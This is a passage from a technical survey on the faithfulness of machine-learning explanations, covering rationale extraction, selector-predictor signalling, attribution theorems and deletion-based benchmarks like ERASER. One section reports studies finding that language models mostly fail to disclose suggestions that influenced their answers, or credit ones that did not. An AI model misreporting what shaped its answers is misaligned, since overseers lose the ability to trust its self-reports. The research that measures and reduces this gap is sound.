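cost = (predicted rating − y)² + λ₁ Σ zₜ + λ₂ Σ |zₜ − zₜ₋₁|,

where zₜ is 1 if word t is in the selection and 0 otherwise. The first term is the prediction error. The second charges for every selected word, and the third charges whenever a selected phrase begins or ends. Three neighbouring words in the middle of a review cost 3λ₁ + 2λ₂, while three scattered words cost 3λ₁ + 6λ₂. Lei and colleagues set λ₂ to twice λ₁, which makes the scattered words about twice as expensive. With λ₁ = 0.0003, one phrase of ten words costs 0.0042. That is a substantial charge, since a predictor that used full reviews had a mean squared error of 0.0087.

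The prediction error in this formula is the distance from the reviewer's rating, not from another model's prediction, so the method cannot explain an existing classifier.

Training the selector is difficult because a word is either in or out. A tiny change in the selector's parameters leaves any particular selection as it was, so the prediction error has no useful slope. The probability of drawing that selection does change smoothly, however. Lei and colleagues therefore minimise the average cost over all selections, whose gradient is

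∂E[cost]/∂θ = E[cost · ∂ log p(z | x)/∂θ],

where θ stands for the selector's parameters and p(z | x) is the probability of selection z for review x. The average review has 145 words and so 2¹⁴⁵ possible selections. The software samples a few of them and averages the results, which gradually makes expensive selections less likely and cheap ones more likely. The estimate is noisy because it relies on so few samples.

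Lei and colleagues tested the rationales on 994 reviews in which annotators had marked what each sentence was about. They trained a separate model for each aspect of the beer and measured precision, the share of selected words that came from sentences about that aspect:

| Method | Appearance | Smell | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selector and predictor | 96.3% | 95.1% | 80.2% |
| Highest attention weights | 80.6% | 88.4% | 65.3% |
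| Linear model of words and word pairs | 38.3% | 21.6% | 24.9% |

Each method selected about 13–14% of the words for appearance and 7% for the other two aspects. The methods are good at finding the right topic. But every token in the right sentence counts as correct, including articles and punctuation, so high precision does not show that the selected words express the opinion.

### Other ways to train the choice

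Bastings, Aziz and Titov (2019), in *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables*, replaced the yes-or-no draw with one that has a slope. Their HardKuma distribution produces numbers from 0 to 1, with a nonzero chance of exactly 0 or exactly 1. *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?* (2020) explains the method for a closely related distribution. The software draws a number between 0 and 1, stretches the range slightly at both ends, and then sets anything below 0 to 0 and anything above 1 to 1. If the stretched range runs from −0.1 to 1.1, a draw of 0.05 becomes −0.04 and then 0, 0.5 stays at 0.5, and 0.97 becomes 1.064 and then 1. Each result is a function of the selector's output and a separate random number, so the chain rule can be applied to it. Bastings and colleagues also let the user specify how much text to extract.

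*Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (Jain et al., 2020) introduces FRESH, a method that avoids joint training. FRESH scores the words with any attribution method, such as attention or gradients, keeps the top-scoring snippet, and trains a separate predictor on the snippets alone. The scores don't have to be faithful to the model that produced them. Jain and colleagues argue that the snippet is still a faithful explanation of the predictor's output, because the predictor receives no other text.

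Models that predict from only the selected text usually lose some accuracy. For long film reviews, Jacovi and Goldberg list error rate increases of 22% for Lei and colleagues' method, 13% for HardKuma and 15% for FRESH, compared with similar models that use the full text.

### What "faithful by construction" leaves out

The predictor receives only the selected words, but the selector receives the whole input. Changing an unselected word can therefore change the selection, and with it the prediction. If "only these words matter" means that changing the other words would not change the output, it is true of the predictor but can be false of the whole system.

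Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with an invented film review: "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." Suppose "Iran" is strongly associated with negative reviews in the training data. Suppose also that the selector was trained to imitate rationales written by people, who would avoid giving that word as a reason. The selector could classify the review as negative because of "Iran" and pass on only "disappointed". Replacing "Iran" with "Hawaii" would then turn the prediction positive, even though "Iran" is not in the rationale.

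The selection can even convey the label without using the meaning of any word. A selector could pick a full stop from every positive review and a comma from every negative one, and the predictor would only need to learn which mark stands for which class. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (Yu, Chang and colleagues, 2019) calls this degeneration. In its simplest example, the selector picks the first word of the text for one class and the last word for the other. The rationale is one word long and predicts the label perfectly, so it satisfies every condition in Lei and colleagues' training objective.

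Yu and colleagues' remedy is a third network that tries to predict the label from the words left over. If Lₚ is the predictor's error and L꜀ is the third network's error, the selector pays a penalty of

max(Lₚ − L꜀ + h, 0),

which disappears only when the leftover words predict the label worse than the selected ones by a margin of h. In the full-stop scheme, all the informative words are left over, so the third network does well and the selector pays. (Researchers call a rationale comprehensive if it leaves little useful information behind.)

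They tested this on short passages about a beer's appearance, selecting about eight words from each. They also tried a selector that first predicts the label from the full text and then chooses words to match, which makes signalling easier. These are the accuracies of predictors trained on the selected words and on the leftover words:

| Selector | Selected words | Leftover words |
|---|---|---|
| Lei and colleagues' design | 81.4% | 74.6% |
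| The same, with the third network | 82.9% | 73.2% |
| Predicts the label first | 87.0% | 85.8% |
| The same, with the third network | 85.3% | 73.6% |

A classifier that used the whole passage reached 87.1%. The rationales in the third row gave excellent accuracy, but the leftover words were nearly as informative, which a check of the rationales alone would miss. The third network largely fixed this but lowered accuracy by 1.7 points. The leftover words were also less useful to people, who said they could not tell the sentiment from those words alone in 54.0% of cases with the full method, compared with 43.5% for Lei and colleagues' design.

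This remedy makes the selector include informative words, but the predictor may still not use them. If the selector passes on "pretty gross" together with a comma, the predictor could still rely on the comma.

Jacovi and Goldberg looked for traces of signalling in trained systems. They hid all the words and tried to predict each system's decision from the pattern of selected and unselected positions. For film reviews, where guessing gives 50%, they were right 69% of the time with Lei and colleagues' method and 54% with FRESH. For news articles in four categories, where guessing gives 25%, they were right 41% of the time with Lei and colleagues' method, 35% with FRESH and 42% with HardKuma. In a second test, they used only the length of the highlighted text and its counts of punctuation marks and capital letters. These predicted the decisions on news articles better than the same measures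 of the full text did. For Lei and colleagues' method, the highlighted text gave 47% accuracy and the full text gave 41%.

Some of these patterns could arise without any signalling. If complaints tend to be longer than compliments, for example, the length of a rationale reveals something about the label. Jacovi and Goldberg accept that their tests don't show that the predictors used these patterns. The tests do show that the information was available, and nothing in the training prevented the predictors from using it.

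### What readers take a highlight to mean

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that faithfulness alone is not enough, because people also infer a purpose behind a highlight. A reader can naturally take it as a summary, chosen before the decision and containing everything that informed it, or as evidence, chosen afterwards to support the decision. Training the selector and predictor jointly guarantees neither. If the selector has already implicitly determined the label, the highlight is not a summary. Nor is it evidence for an earlier decision, since the predictor makes none before it receives the highlight.

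Two hypothetical systems rate the same mixed review of a book holder as positive. One highlights only the word "nice", and the other highlights a longer passage that summarises the review. If a customer complains that the product's sturdiness should not have counted, the first highlight is no help, because the selector, the component that chooses the highlight, may have weighed sturdiness before choosing "nice". The second system appears easier to check, but this holds only if its selector did nothing more than summarise.

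Predict-select-verify supports the evidence reading. The model first makes its prediction from the full text, so the selector cannot influence it and accuracy does not suffer. The resulting claim is weaker, because a verified highlight shows only that the highlighted words are enough to produce the same prediction. The model may still have used the other words, as it does with "not" in the toy model.

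### Patterns that the selector creates

Signalling may not require a selector that can already predict the label. Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* that it can grow from chance patterns, even in data where punctuation is unrelated to the label. For example, if every review contains a full stop, an untrained selector might happen to pick one from 60 of 100 positive reviews and 40 of 100 negative ones. Of the full stops that the predictor receives, 60% then come from positive reviews. Once the predictor learns this, the selector lowers its loss by picking full stops from positive reviews more often, which strengthens the pattern.

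To test the idea, they trained a selector on reviews of beer aroma with only the length and continuity penalties, so that it picked about 10% of the text without regard to the label. A predictor trained on these fragments was about 95% accurate on its training data, close to a predictor trained on full reviews. The full-review predictor was right only about 58% of the time when given the same fragments. They conclude that the fragments contained little real sentiment and that the predictor trained on them had learned meaningless patterns.

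The two numbers make the experiment look more decisive than it is. The full-review predictor had never been trained on fragments, so its 58% may understate how much sentiment they contained. The other predictor did much worse on new reviews, so some of its 95% probably came from ordinary memorisation. The argument about feedback between the two networks does not depend on these figures.

Their remedy adds an attacker, a network that picks words from a review to make the predictor give the wrong label. If the predictor has learned to link full stops with praise, the attacker can pick one from a negative review. Training then pushes the predictor towards a 50–50 prediction on whatever the attacker picks. The attacker succeeded very often before this extra training and around 50% of the time after it, which is close to chance. That drop is more direct evidence about signalling than agreement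 with human annotators, which also improved. The F1 score, which combines precision with the share of human-marked words that the selector found, was higher than the standard method's in all nine comparisons on beer reviews, with the largest gain from 48.8 to 57.8.

### Larger encoders, worse rationales

Lei and colleagues used small recurrent networks, which process a text word by word. Yuan, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models*, found that BERT selected worse words than a recurrent network, although it has learned from far more text. On beer aroma, the standard method had an F1 score of 44.9 with a three-layer recurrent network and 32.0 with BERT. Three methods designed to improve rationales also lost 12 to 18 points when BERT replaced the recurrent network. Liu and colleagues report a similar gap on beer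 appearance. With about 10% of the text selected, one of these methods scored 50.8 with a recurrent network and 26.4 with BERT. Their attacker raised the BERT score only to 33.6.

Yuan and colleagues also counted failures in which BERT predicted correctly from a nearly meaningless selection. In 48% of test reviews, BERT predicted correctly from a selection that contained at most a fifth of the human-marked words and was at least 30% punctuation or small grammatical words such as "of" and "the". The 30% threshold is lenient because such items make up a large share of ordinary English. With a 50% threshold, the figure was 12%.

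They blame the way transformers mix information between positions. By the last layer, the vector at each position reflects much of the text, so the vectors have become similar to one another. They found much less variance between positions in the final layer than in the other layers of BERT and two related models. A selector that uses the final layer's vectors has trouble telling an informative word from a comma. Their method uses the early layers for selection and the later ones for prediction, and discards irrelevant words along the way. It scored up to 17 points higher than earlier methods that used pretrained models.

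A selector can also pick the wrong words without any signalling. Drinkers who like a beer's smell usually like its taste, so a sentence about taste helps predict the smell rating. Lei and colleagues removed many reviews from their training data to weaken such correlations. Plyler and Chi (2025), in *Iterative Counterfactual Data Augmentation*, add edited reviews instead. For example, they aim to turn "This beer smells great. It tastes fantastic" into a negative example in which the beer smells terrible but still tastes fantastic, so that taste no longer predicts the label. Each round uses the current selector to determine which words to edit, then trains a new selector on the enlarged data for the next round. Their analysis suggests that the errors shrink with each round if the first selector is accurate enough, and that otherwise the selectors can end up picking words about the wrong aspect.

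This changes the model as well as its explanation. If a model predicts smell ratings from remarks about taste, a rationale about taste is faithful, and someone checking for shortcuts would want to see it.

### Asking a language model what it relied on

A language model can produce a rationale on request, the same way it produces any other text. This process doesn't ensure that the words in the rationale affected the model's answer, so researchers check by changing the input.

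Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, had two models classify short texts and name the most important word in each. They then blacked out that word and asked for the classification again in a new session. They counted the explanation as faithful if the classification changed. When classifying the sentiment of tweets, the smaller model's explanations were faithful 12% of the time and the larger model's 14%.

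These figures are better than they look, because in many texts no single word can change the classification. Doi and colleagues also blacked out every word in turn to find the one that most reduced the probability of the model's answer. Blacking out even that word changed the classification in only 34% of texts for the smaller model and 30% for the larger. Training the models to name that word raised their scores to 30% and 26%, although the smaller model's score on news articles fell from 25% to 20%. Training them on the correct classifications instead made almost no difference.

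*From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) argues that such tests are unreliable for language models because the same prompt can give different answers on different runs, and removing a comma can change an answer. A model may also guess the sentiment from general knowledge after every emotional word is removed, or refuse to answer because the altered text looks strange. These objections are strongest when the test damages a sentence, and weaker when it removes a separate piece of information and leaves an ordinary question.

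Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, use a test of the second kind. They ask a factual question and add a remark such as "I think the answer is X, but I'm really not sure". The model has to end its reply with a line naming any supplied information its answer depends on, or "none". They then ask the question four more times without the remark. The suggestion counts as influential if the model gave the suggested answer with the remark and at most once in the four runs without it. It counts as non-influential if the model gave a different answer despite the remark, or gave the suggested one at least three times without it. They leave out the cases in between.

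A model can fail to mention an influential suggestion (an omission) or credit one that made no difference (a false attribution). Across 1,708 questions, nine of eleven frontier models omitted 69–99% of influential suggestions. The other two, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5.5, omitted fewer but made many more false attributions. The table shows some of the results, with an 8-billion-parameter open model before and after training:

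| Model | Omissions | False attributions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 99% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 90% | 2% |
| GPT-6.1-sol | 83% | 4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 45% | 23% |
| GPT-5 mini | 29% | 65% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 94% | 1% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 32% | 10% |

Zhou and colleagues trained the model on its own replies, rewriting only the last line of each to match the result of the removal test. Shuffling these corrected lines between examples removed the benefit, so the model had learned more than a format. Its statements also remained better than chance when its answer agreed with the suggestion, where a user cannot tell whether the model relied on the suggestion or agreed with it by coincidence.

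The model's learning was fairly specific to the training examples. Training on users' suggestions alone made its statements about search results less accurate. Training on four kinds of information helped with some other kinds, but hardly at all with notes in the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions. Teaching the model to acknowledge a suggestion in its reasoning, which users did not see, did not make its final line more accurate than guessing.

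In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap between detecting an influence and disclosing it. They inserted single words into questions, such as "secretly" in "Jordan stayed late at the office", and trained models to answer yes or no when asked whether the word had changed their answer. The models became much better at this but still rarely mentioned the word when they explained their answers. A second form of training rewarded explanations that mentioned the word only if it had changed the answer. The correlation between influence and mention rose from near zero to 0.54 for one model and 0.40 for another. However, the researchers computed the influence labels before training and did not update them, so they warn that some of the gain may come from the models' answers drifting towards the old labels.

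Zhou and colleagues do not claim that their trained model inspects its own computation. The model could instead have learned that it tends to adopt suggestions on obscure questions, and answer accordingly. They also note that a suggestion can reinforce an answer the model would have given anyway. The removal test counts such a suggestion as having no influence, even if the network used it.

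## What theorems establish

A theorem covers every model that meets its conditions, not only the models and inputs that somebody tried in an experiment. How much we can learn about an explanation from a theorem depends on those conditions and on exactly which property it proves.

### Axioms and uniqueness

In this field, an axiom is a condition that scores must meet. The Shapley value is the only rule that meets four of these axioms together.

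Sundararajan and colleagues defended integrated gradients with a similar list of properties: completeness, additivity across models, equal treatment of interchangeable features, zero scores for features the model ignores, and identical scores for networks with identical outputs. The list also includes sensitivity, which requires a non-zero score for a feature if the input and the baseline differ only in that feature and produce different outputs.

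A uniqueness theorem proves that only one rule meets every condition on a list, but not that those conditions capture what a reader wants from an explanation. None of the Shapley conditions requires that a reader be able to predict the output after a change. The misleading zero for "good" in the toy model, for example, violates none of them. Completeness makes such results more likely, because it requires the scores of two single words to include their joint effect of −4.

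Deng and colleagues describe the uniqueness of the Shapley value as "strong theoretical justification for its attribution faithfulness". This is right only if faithfulness means meeting those four conditions. The value is also unique only after someone chooses what replaces a missing feature. Marginal and conditional removal gave different scores for the same model and input, and each set of scores was the unique Shapley value for the outputs produced by that removal method. Sarpong and Commey conclude that which of two explanations is correct usually depends on which axioms one prefers.

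The original uniqueness claim for the straight path of integrated gradients was wrong. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give a counterexample for features between 0 and 1. If feature i differs from its baseline by dᵢ, their path has covered the fraction t^(dᵢ²) of that distance at time t, instead of t. The path still treats features with equal distances alike, because they move together, but it can change the scores when the distances differ. For F = x₁x₂, a baseline of zeros and an input of (1, ½), the straight path gives each feature 0.25, while the bent path gives 0.4 to x₁ and 0.1 to x₂.

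*Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients* (2021) presents another counterexample but still recommends the straight-line path as the simplest choice. Simplicity is a sensible reason to prefer a method, though a weaker one than uniqueness. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn have since characterised integrated gradients with four other sets of conditions.

*A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) corrects the claim that completeness guarantees sensitivity. Suppose only x₁ differs from the baseline and the output differs by 5. A method could give all 5 to x₂ and still be complete. Integrated gradients cannot do this, because it multiplies each score by the feature's distance from the baseline, which is zero for x₂.

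### Predicting the effect of a change

Users often treat scores as predictions. For example, Bilodeau and colleagues cite a 2021 paper on eligibility criteria for cancer trials, in which Ruishan Liu and colleagues took Shapley values close to zero to mean that a criterion had no effect on patients' overall survival. Bilodeau and colleagues asked when scores justify such conclusions.

The theorems concern a user who sees only the feature importance scores and has to decide between two hypotheses about the model, for example that raising an applicant's income slightly raises the model's output or that it lowers it. The user's success rate under each hypothesis is the lowest chance of deciding correctly across all models that fit that hypothesis. The two rates add up to 100% for someone who always answers "raises" (100% and 0%) and for someone who tosses a coin (50% and 50%).

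Bilodeau and colleagues prove that if the scores come from a complete and linear method, the two rates cannot add up to more than 100%, however the user interprets the scores. Linear here means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, then each feature gets the score it would get if its function were the whole model. SHAP and integrated gradients are both complete and linear.

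The theorem assumes that the baseline includes some values of the feature outside the range of changes the user is asking about. It also assumes that the class of possible models contains functions that behave in the specified way within that range and follow straight lines of any slope outside it. Large enough ReLU networks satisfy this second assumption.

The proof uses models that depend on a single feature. Completeness then requires the feature's score to equal the model's output at the input minus its average output over the baseline. Suppose the input is x = 0 and the baseline is spread evenly between −1 and 1. The functions f(x) = x and f(x) = −x both equal 0 at the input and average 0 over the baseline, so both get a score of 0, even though one increases with x and the other decreases.

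A non-zero score is no more reliable. Keep each function as it is between −0.2 and 0.2, but make it drop by 3.125 for each unit of distance beyond that range, on both sides. The average output falls to −1, so both scores become +1:

| Function near x = 0 | Function beyond ±0.2 | Average output | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises (x) | Continues in a straight line | 0 | 0 |
| Falls (−x) | Continues in a straight line | 0 | 0 |
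| Rises (x) | Drops on both sides | −1 | +1 |
| Falls (−x) | Drops on both sides | −1 | +1 |

By changing the slope of the outer parts, one can give any score to any behaviour near the input.

This result is about the change claim. A score of +1 in the table is correct as a credit claim, because the output at 0 is 1 higher than the average. SHAP and integrated gradients meet both of the theorem's conditions, and the theorem shows what users cannot infer from their scores. Sarpong and Commey misdescribe it as showing that no attribution method can meet a small set of reasonable conditions at once.

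The theorem also doesn't directly cover a feature with only two values, such as a word that is present or absent. The zero for "good" in the toy model comes from an interaction instead.

### Experiments on trained networks

The success rates in the theorem are for the least favourable models, which training might never produce. Bilodeau and colleagues first addressed this with a simple class of models, f(x) = axⁿ − x, where a is random. For a suitable baseline, a complete and linear score at x = 1 differs in sign from the slope between 25% and 50% of the time.

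They then tested trained networks on five tabular datasets (wine, credit approval, chess, proteins and abalone) and three datasets of small images. For each dataset, they trained ten networks with different random seeds, explained the predictions for 20 test examples, and changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range. The two tasks were to predict from a feature's score whether raising the feature gave a higher average output than lowering it, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature.

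SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all of these tests. On tabular data, plain gradients, SmoothGrad and a version of LIME that samples close to the input sometimes did much better. On images, every method performed close to random guessing. Bilodeau and colleagues suspect that the networks trained on tabular data had learned simpler functions, whose local slopes are more informative.

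The results for images are harder to interpret. Each feature was a single pixel, and people rarely use a heatmap to predict the effect of changing one pixel. The failure of gradients is also surprising, since a 10% change in one pixel is small. Rounding may have contributed, because when Bilodeau and colleagues tried smaller changes, the computed output sometimes did not change at all. The results for tabular data are more convincing evidence that the theorem describes a practical problem.

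### Gradients, smoothness and direct queries

The gradient is not a complete method, so the theorem does not apply to it. In the table above, the gradient at 0 is +1 for both rising functions and −1 for both falling ones, which is correct for small changes.

How small the change must be depends on the model. The function f(x) = Kx² has a slope of zero at x = 0, like a constant function, but changing x by 0.1 raises the output by 0.01K, which grows without limit as K increases. Bilodeau and colleagues state their result for gradients with one size of change for a whole class of models, which requires the class to exclude functions that curve this sharply.

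Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, make this condition precise for tabular data. They call an explanation informative if it rules out some pattern of predictions on other inputs that the model's output alone would allow. Gradients are uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function, but informative if the slopes and their rate of change have known limits. For example, if the slope is 3 and changes by at most 2 per unit, raising the feature by 0.5 must raise the output by 1.25 to 1.75.

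Marginal Shapley values are provably informative for decision trees of limited depth but not for trees of unlimited depth. These values depend only on the average output and on the outputs for inputs that share at least one feature value with the input being explained. A deep enough tree can isolate a finite sample of other inputs in tiny regions and give them any outputs without changing the Shapley values. This remains true for any finite number of explanations.

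Günther and colleagues count an explanation as informative only if it rules something out with certainty. A score that doesn't could still be evidence that some behaviours are more likely than others, particularly if training tends to produce smooth functions, and they leave such arguments to future work. They accept that uninformative explanations can be useful for exploring data or finding bugs. But someone who relies on a score to contest a loan decision also needs evidence that the model is smooth or simple enough for the score to be informative.

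Running the model again often answers the question directly, and for a deleted word a single run is enough. A numerical feature has many possible values, so Bilodeau and colleagues propose testing random ones. If the output cannot change faster than a known rate, any large effect extends over a range of values, and enough random tries will find it. For ten pixels covered by a watermark, they calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect a change of more than 1% in the output with over 90% reliability and no false alarms. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together. Knowing the maximum rate of change does not help complete and linear methods, because the proof that they fail also applies to models with such a limit.

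### Different neighbourhoods

*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) offers a reason why methods give different scores for the same prediction. It proves that eight methods all fit a weighted sum to the model, but over different sets of inputs and with different measures of error. LIME, KernelSHAP and occlusion match the model's outputs on inputs with features removed, while C-LIME matches outputs on noisy copies of the input. SmoothGrad matches the model's gradients on noisy copies, and the plain gradient is the limit as the noise shrinks to zero. Integrated gradients matches gradients along the line from zero to the input, and gradient times input uses only the end of that line at the input. DeepLIFT and Grad-CAM do not fit this description.

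Han and colleagues then prove that no explanation can be accurate everywhere if the model is more complex than a weighted sum. However well an explanation fits one neighbourhood, its error in some other neighbourhood is at least as large as the smallest worst-case error any weighted sum could achieve. The surrogates for the toy model were a small example, since changing the neighbourhood only moved the error to other inputs.

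It therefore makes little sense to ask for the best explanation without saying which inputs it should cover. Bilodeau and colleagues point out that their own theorem is more damaging in one respect, because it shows that complete and linear scores can mislead users about the model's behavior right around the input. Han and colleagues prove only that an explanation fails somewhere, perhaps far from any input of interest.

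If the model is itself a weighted sum, one explanation can fit every neighbourhood. Han and colleagues use this case as a test, requiring that a method be able to recover such a model exactly. This requirement is good for someone who wants to predict outputs, but it matters less for dividing credit among the inputs. For f(x) = 3x at x = 2, the gradient is the weight, 3, while integrated gradients with a baseline of zero gives 6, the amount x contributed to the output.

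### Useful advice can be unstable

*Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven, 2022) proves that for some models, no attribution method can both provide recourse and be robust. A method provides recourse if it shows people what to change to get a better decision, which someone whose application is rejected may want to know. It is robust if people with nearly identical applications get nearly identical explanations, which also seems reasonable to expect.

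Here the scores give a direction in which to change the features. A method provides recourse if following that direction leads to a good enough result whenever one is reachable. It is robust if the scores change continuously with the input.

A model with one feature is enough to show the conflict. Let f(x) = x², and suppose a user wants to raise the output by at least 0.5 and can move x by at most 1. Moving left by 1 changes the output by 1 − 2x, which is enough if x is at most 0.25. Moving right by 1 is enough if x is at least −0.25. For its sign to show the user which way to move, the score must be negative below −0.25, where only moving left works, and positive above 0.25, where only moving right works. A continuous score must then be zero somewhere in between, where it gives no direction even though either would work. SmoothGrad, for example, gives 2x, which is zero at x = 0.

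Fokkema and colleagues also describe a system that accepts a profile picture if the person and the background differ enough in brightness. One rejected picture had so little contrast that its owner could have made the background either darker or lighter to get it accepted. The gradient methods gave every pixel a score of zero, SHAP gave every pixel the same tiny negative score, and one version of LIME gave every pixel the same large positive score. Each method therefore scored the person and the background alike, but brightening or darkening the whole picture would not have changed the contrast.

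A jump in the explanation can be the right response, so the theorem is less troubling than its title suggests. In the example with x², a user at −0.3 has to move left and a user at 0.3 has to move right. Fokkema and colleagues agree that recourse should take priority when it is the purpose of the explanation. They suggest listing several directions that work, so that a small change in the input need not reverse the advice.

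Both properties are possible for some models. One sufficient condition is that the acceptable inputs form a region without dents or holes, so that every rejected input has a single nearest acceptable one. The picture example doesn't meet this condition because its acceptable inputs form two separate regions, one with darker backgrounds and one with lighter ones.

### Rankings that change with retraining

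Training usually involves random choices, so training again on the same data can produce a different model. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, consider rankings of features by their overall importance, such as the average size of their SHAP scores over many inputs. They call a ranking faithful if it agrees with the order of the scores in a given model, and stable if it is the same for every retrained model. A total ranking decides every pair of features, with no ties. (They call this "complete", which has nothing to do with completeness in the sense of scores that sum correctly.)

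Suppose one trained model gives a higher score to income than to debt, and another gives a higher score to debt. A total ranking has to put one feature above the other, say income above debt. If the ranking is stable, income also ranks above debt for the second model, so the ranking is not faithful to that model. Therefore no ranking can be total, stable and faithful.

The argument is valid, but most of its conclusion is already in its premise. The practical question is how often retraining reverses the order. Caraker and colleagues argue that reversals are inevitable when two correlated features are interchangeable in the data and the training procedure favours neither, in which case each order is equally likely.

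They checked the argument with Lean, a program that verifies every step of a proof. The central result assumes only the reversal itself. The full set of 305 checked results also relies on assumptions about particular kinds of models. Formalising these assumptions exposed two contradictions in the original versions, which they then fixed. Experiments are still needed to measure how often the premise holds, because the proof only establishes what follows from it.

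Caraker and colleagues therefore surveyed 77 public datasets, training 20 models on each with XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. In 71 datasets, at least one pair of features had a correlation above 0.5. In 52 of the 77 (68%), at least one such pair was unstable, meaning that the less common order of the two features appeared in more than 10% of the models. Datasets with more features have more pairs that could be unstable, and one is enough for a dataset to count. The share was 35% for datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% for the rest.

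Correlated features need to be about equally important for their order to reverse between models. In data on breast tumours, the measurements "worst perimeter" and "worst area" have a correlation of 0.98, and their order differed in 48% of comparisons between models. Another pair had a correlation of 0.82 but different importance, and its order differed in only 2% of comparisons. In a set of loan records, none of the three correlated pairs was unstable.

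The survey used only tree models, but neural networks may be less stable. On the tumour data, 87% of all pairs were unstable across 20 small networks, compared with 37% for XGBoost. Random sampling in KernelSHAP accounts for little of this instability, since repeating the explanation of a single network made only 11% of pairs unstable.

To get stable rankings, Caraker and colleagues average the scores of many models and accept ties between features that the average cannot separate. In simulations, averaging 25 models reduced the rate of reversals to below 1%. For perimeter and area, the rate was still 30% with 25 models. It fell to zero with 50, but they had trained only 50 models, so the averages they compared may all have used the same ones.

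The theorem allows a faithful and total ranking for one fixed network, but it limits what that ranking can show about the world, such as whether a tumour's perimeter matters more than its area. Caraker and colleagues argue that scores for single predictions are on average at least as unstable as overall rankings, if differences between models are roughly independent of differences between inputs. In their simulation of loan decisions, 43% of rejected applicants got a different main reason depending on which of 25 models produced the explanation, though each reason may have been correct for its own model.

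## Tests that delete what the explanation marks

Theorems cover whole classes of models, but users usually want to know whether an explanation is right about one trained network. The most common check is to delete the parts of the input that the explanation marks and run the network again. If those parts mattered, the prediction should change.

This tests the change claim for one kind of deletion. It provides little evidence about credit because it uses only the order of the scores. Doubling all the large scores, for example, would not affect the result.

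### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, proposed two measures for extractive rationales. Let p(x) be the probability that the model gives to its predicted class for the full text x. If r is the rationale and x∖r is the text without it, then

comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x∖r)

sufficiency = p(x) − p(r).

Suppose a model gives "negative" a probability of 0.90 for a full review, 0.30 for the review without the rationale and 0.85 for the rationale alone. Comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60, and sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05. A good rationale has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. The name "sufficiency" is confusing, because a low score means that the rationale is sufficient. Either score falls below zero if the model becomes more confident after the deletion.

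A rationale can do well on one measure and badly on the other. Suppose a review contains both "awful" and "dreadful", and either word alone would produce the 0.90. The rationale "awful" then has a perfect sufficiency of 0 but a poor comprehensiveness, also 0. Comprehensiveness is poor because "dreadful" is enough to produce the 0.90 after "awful" is deleted, so the score doesn't show that "awful" had no effect on the original prediction.

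Attributions have no natural cut-off, so DeYoung and colleagues delete the top-scoring 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the tokens in turn. Plotting the probability against the amount deleted gives a deletion curve, which falls early if the scores put the important words first. They summarise the curve by the average drop,

(1/(K + 1)) Σₖ [p(x) − p(x∖rₖ)],

where k runs from 0 to K, r₀ is empty and K is 5 here. If the probability starts at 0.90 and falls to 0.88, 0.80, 0.70, 0.50 and 0.30, the drops add up to 1.32 and the average is 0.22. The same average for sufficiency comes from keeping the top-scoring tokens instead of deleting them.

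### The ERASER benchmark

ERASER is a collection of seven datasets in which people have marked the evidence for each answer. The texts range from sentence pairs of about 16 tokens to reports of medical trials of nearly 5,000. DeYoung and colleagues used it to compare attention weights, gradients, LIME and random scores as explanations of the same network. They also measured how well each ranking agreed with the human annotators. These are the results for film reviews and for FEVER, a fact-checking dataset:

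| Scores | Film reviews: comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Human agreement | FEVER: comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Human agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.129 | 0.097 | 0.417 | 0.037 | 0.122 | 0.235 |
| Gradient | 0.142 | 0.112 | 0.385 | 0.059 | 0.136 | 0.232 |
| LIME | 0.187 | 0.093 | 0.280 | 0.212 | 0.014 | 0.291 |
| Random | 0.058 | 0.330 | 0.259 | 0.034 | 0.122 | 0.244 |

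LIME had the highest comprehensiveness on six of the seven datasets, while attention agreed best with the annotators on five. On FEVER, deleting the words with the most attention lowered the probability barely more than deleting random words did.

DeYoung and colleagues did not apply the deletion measures to models that predict from extracted words alone, because they considered those rationales faithful by construction. The work on signalling between selector and predictor shows that such rationales are not always faithful.

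### Strange inputs

A review with half its words missing is an out-of-distribution input. The prediction may change because the network lost information it needed, or because it never learned to handle such a text.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large this second effect can be. Their image classifier was right on 76.68% of ordinary photographs, but its accuracy fell to 0.5% when they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each photograph with the average colour. New networks trained from scratch on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the information was therefore still present in the altered photographs, and the original network's accuracy fell mainly because such images were unfamiliar to it.

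Random deletions are a simple baseline, since they also produce strange inputs. Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022) show why this baseline is needed in *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*. When they trained BERT on one collection of reviews and tested it on others, its explanations often scored higher for faithfulness on the unfamiliar reviews, the opposite of what they had expected.

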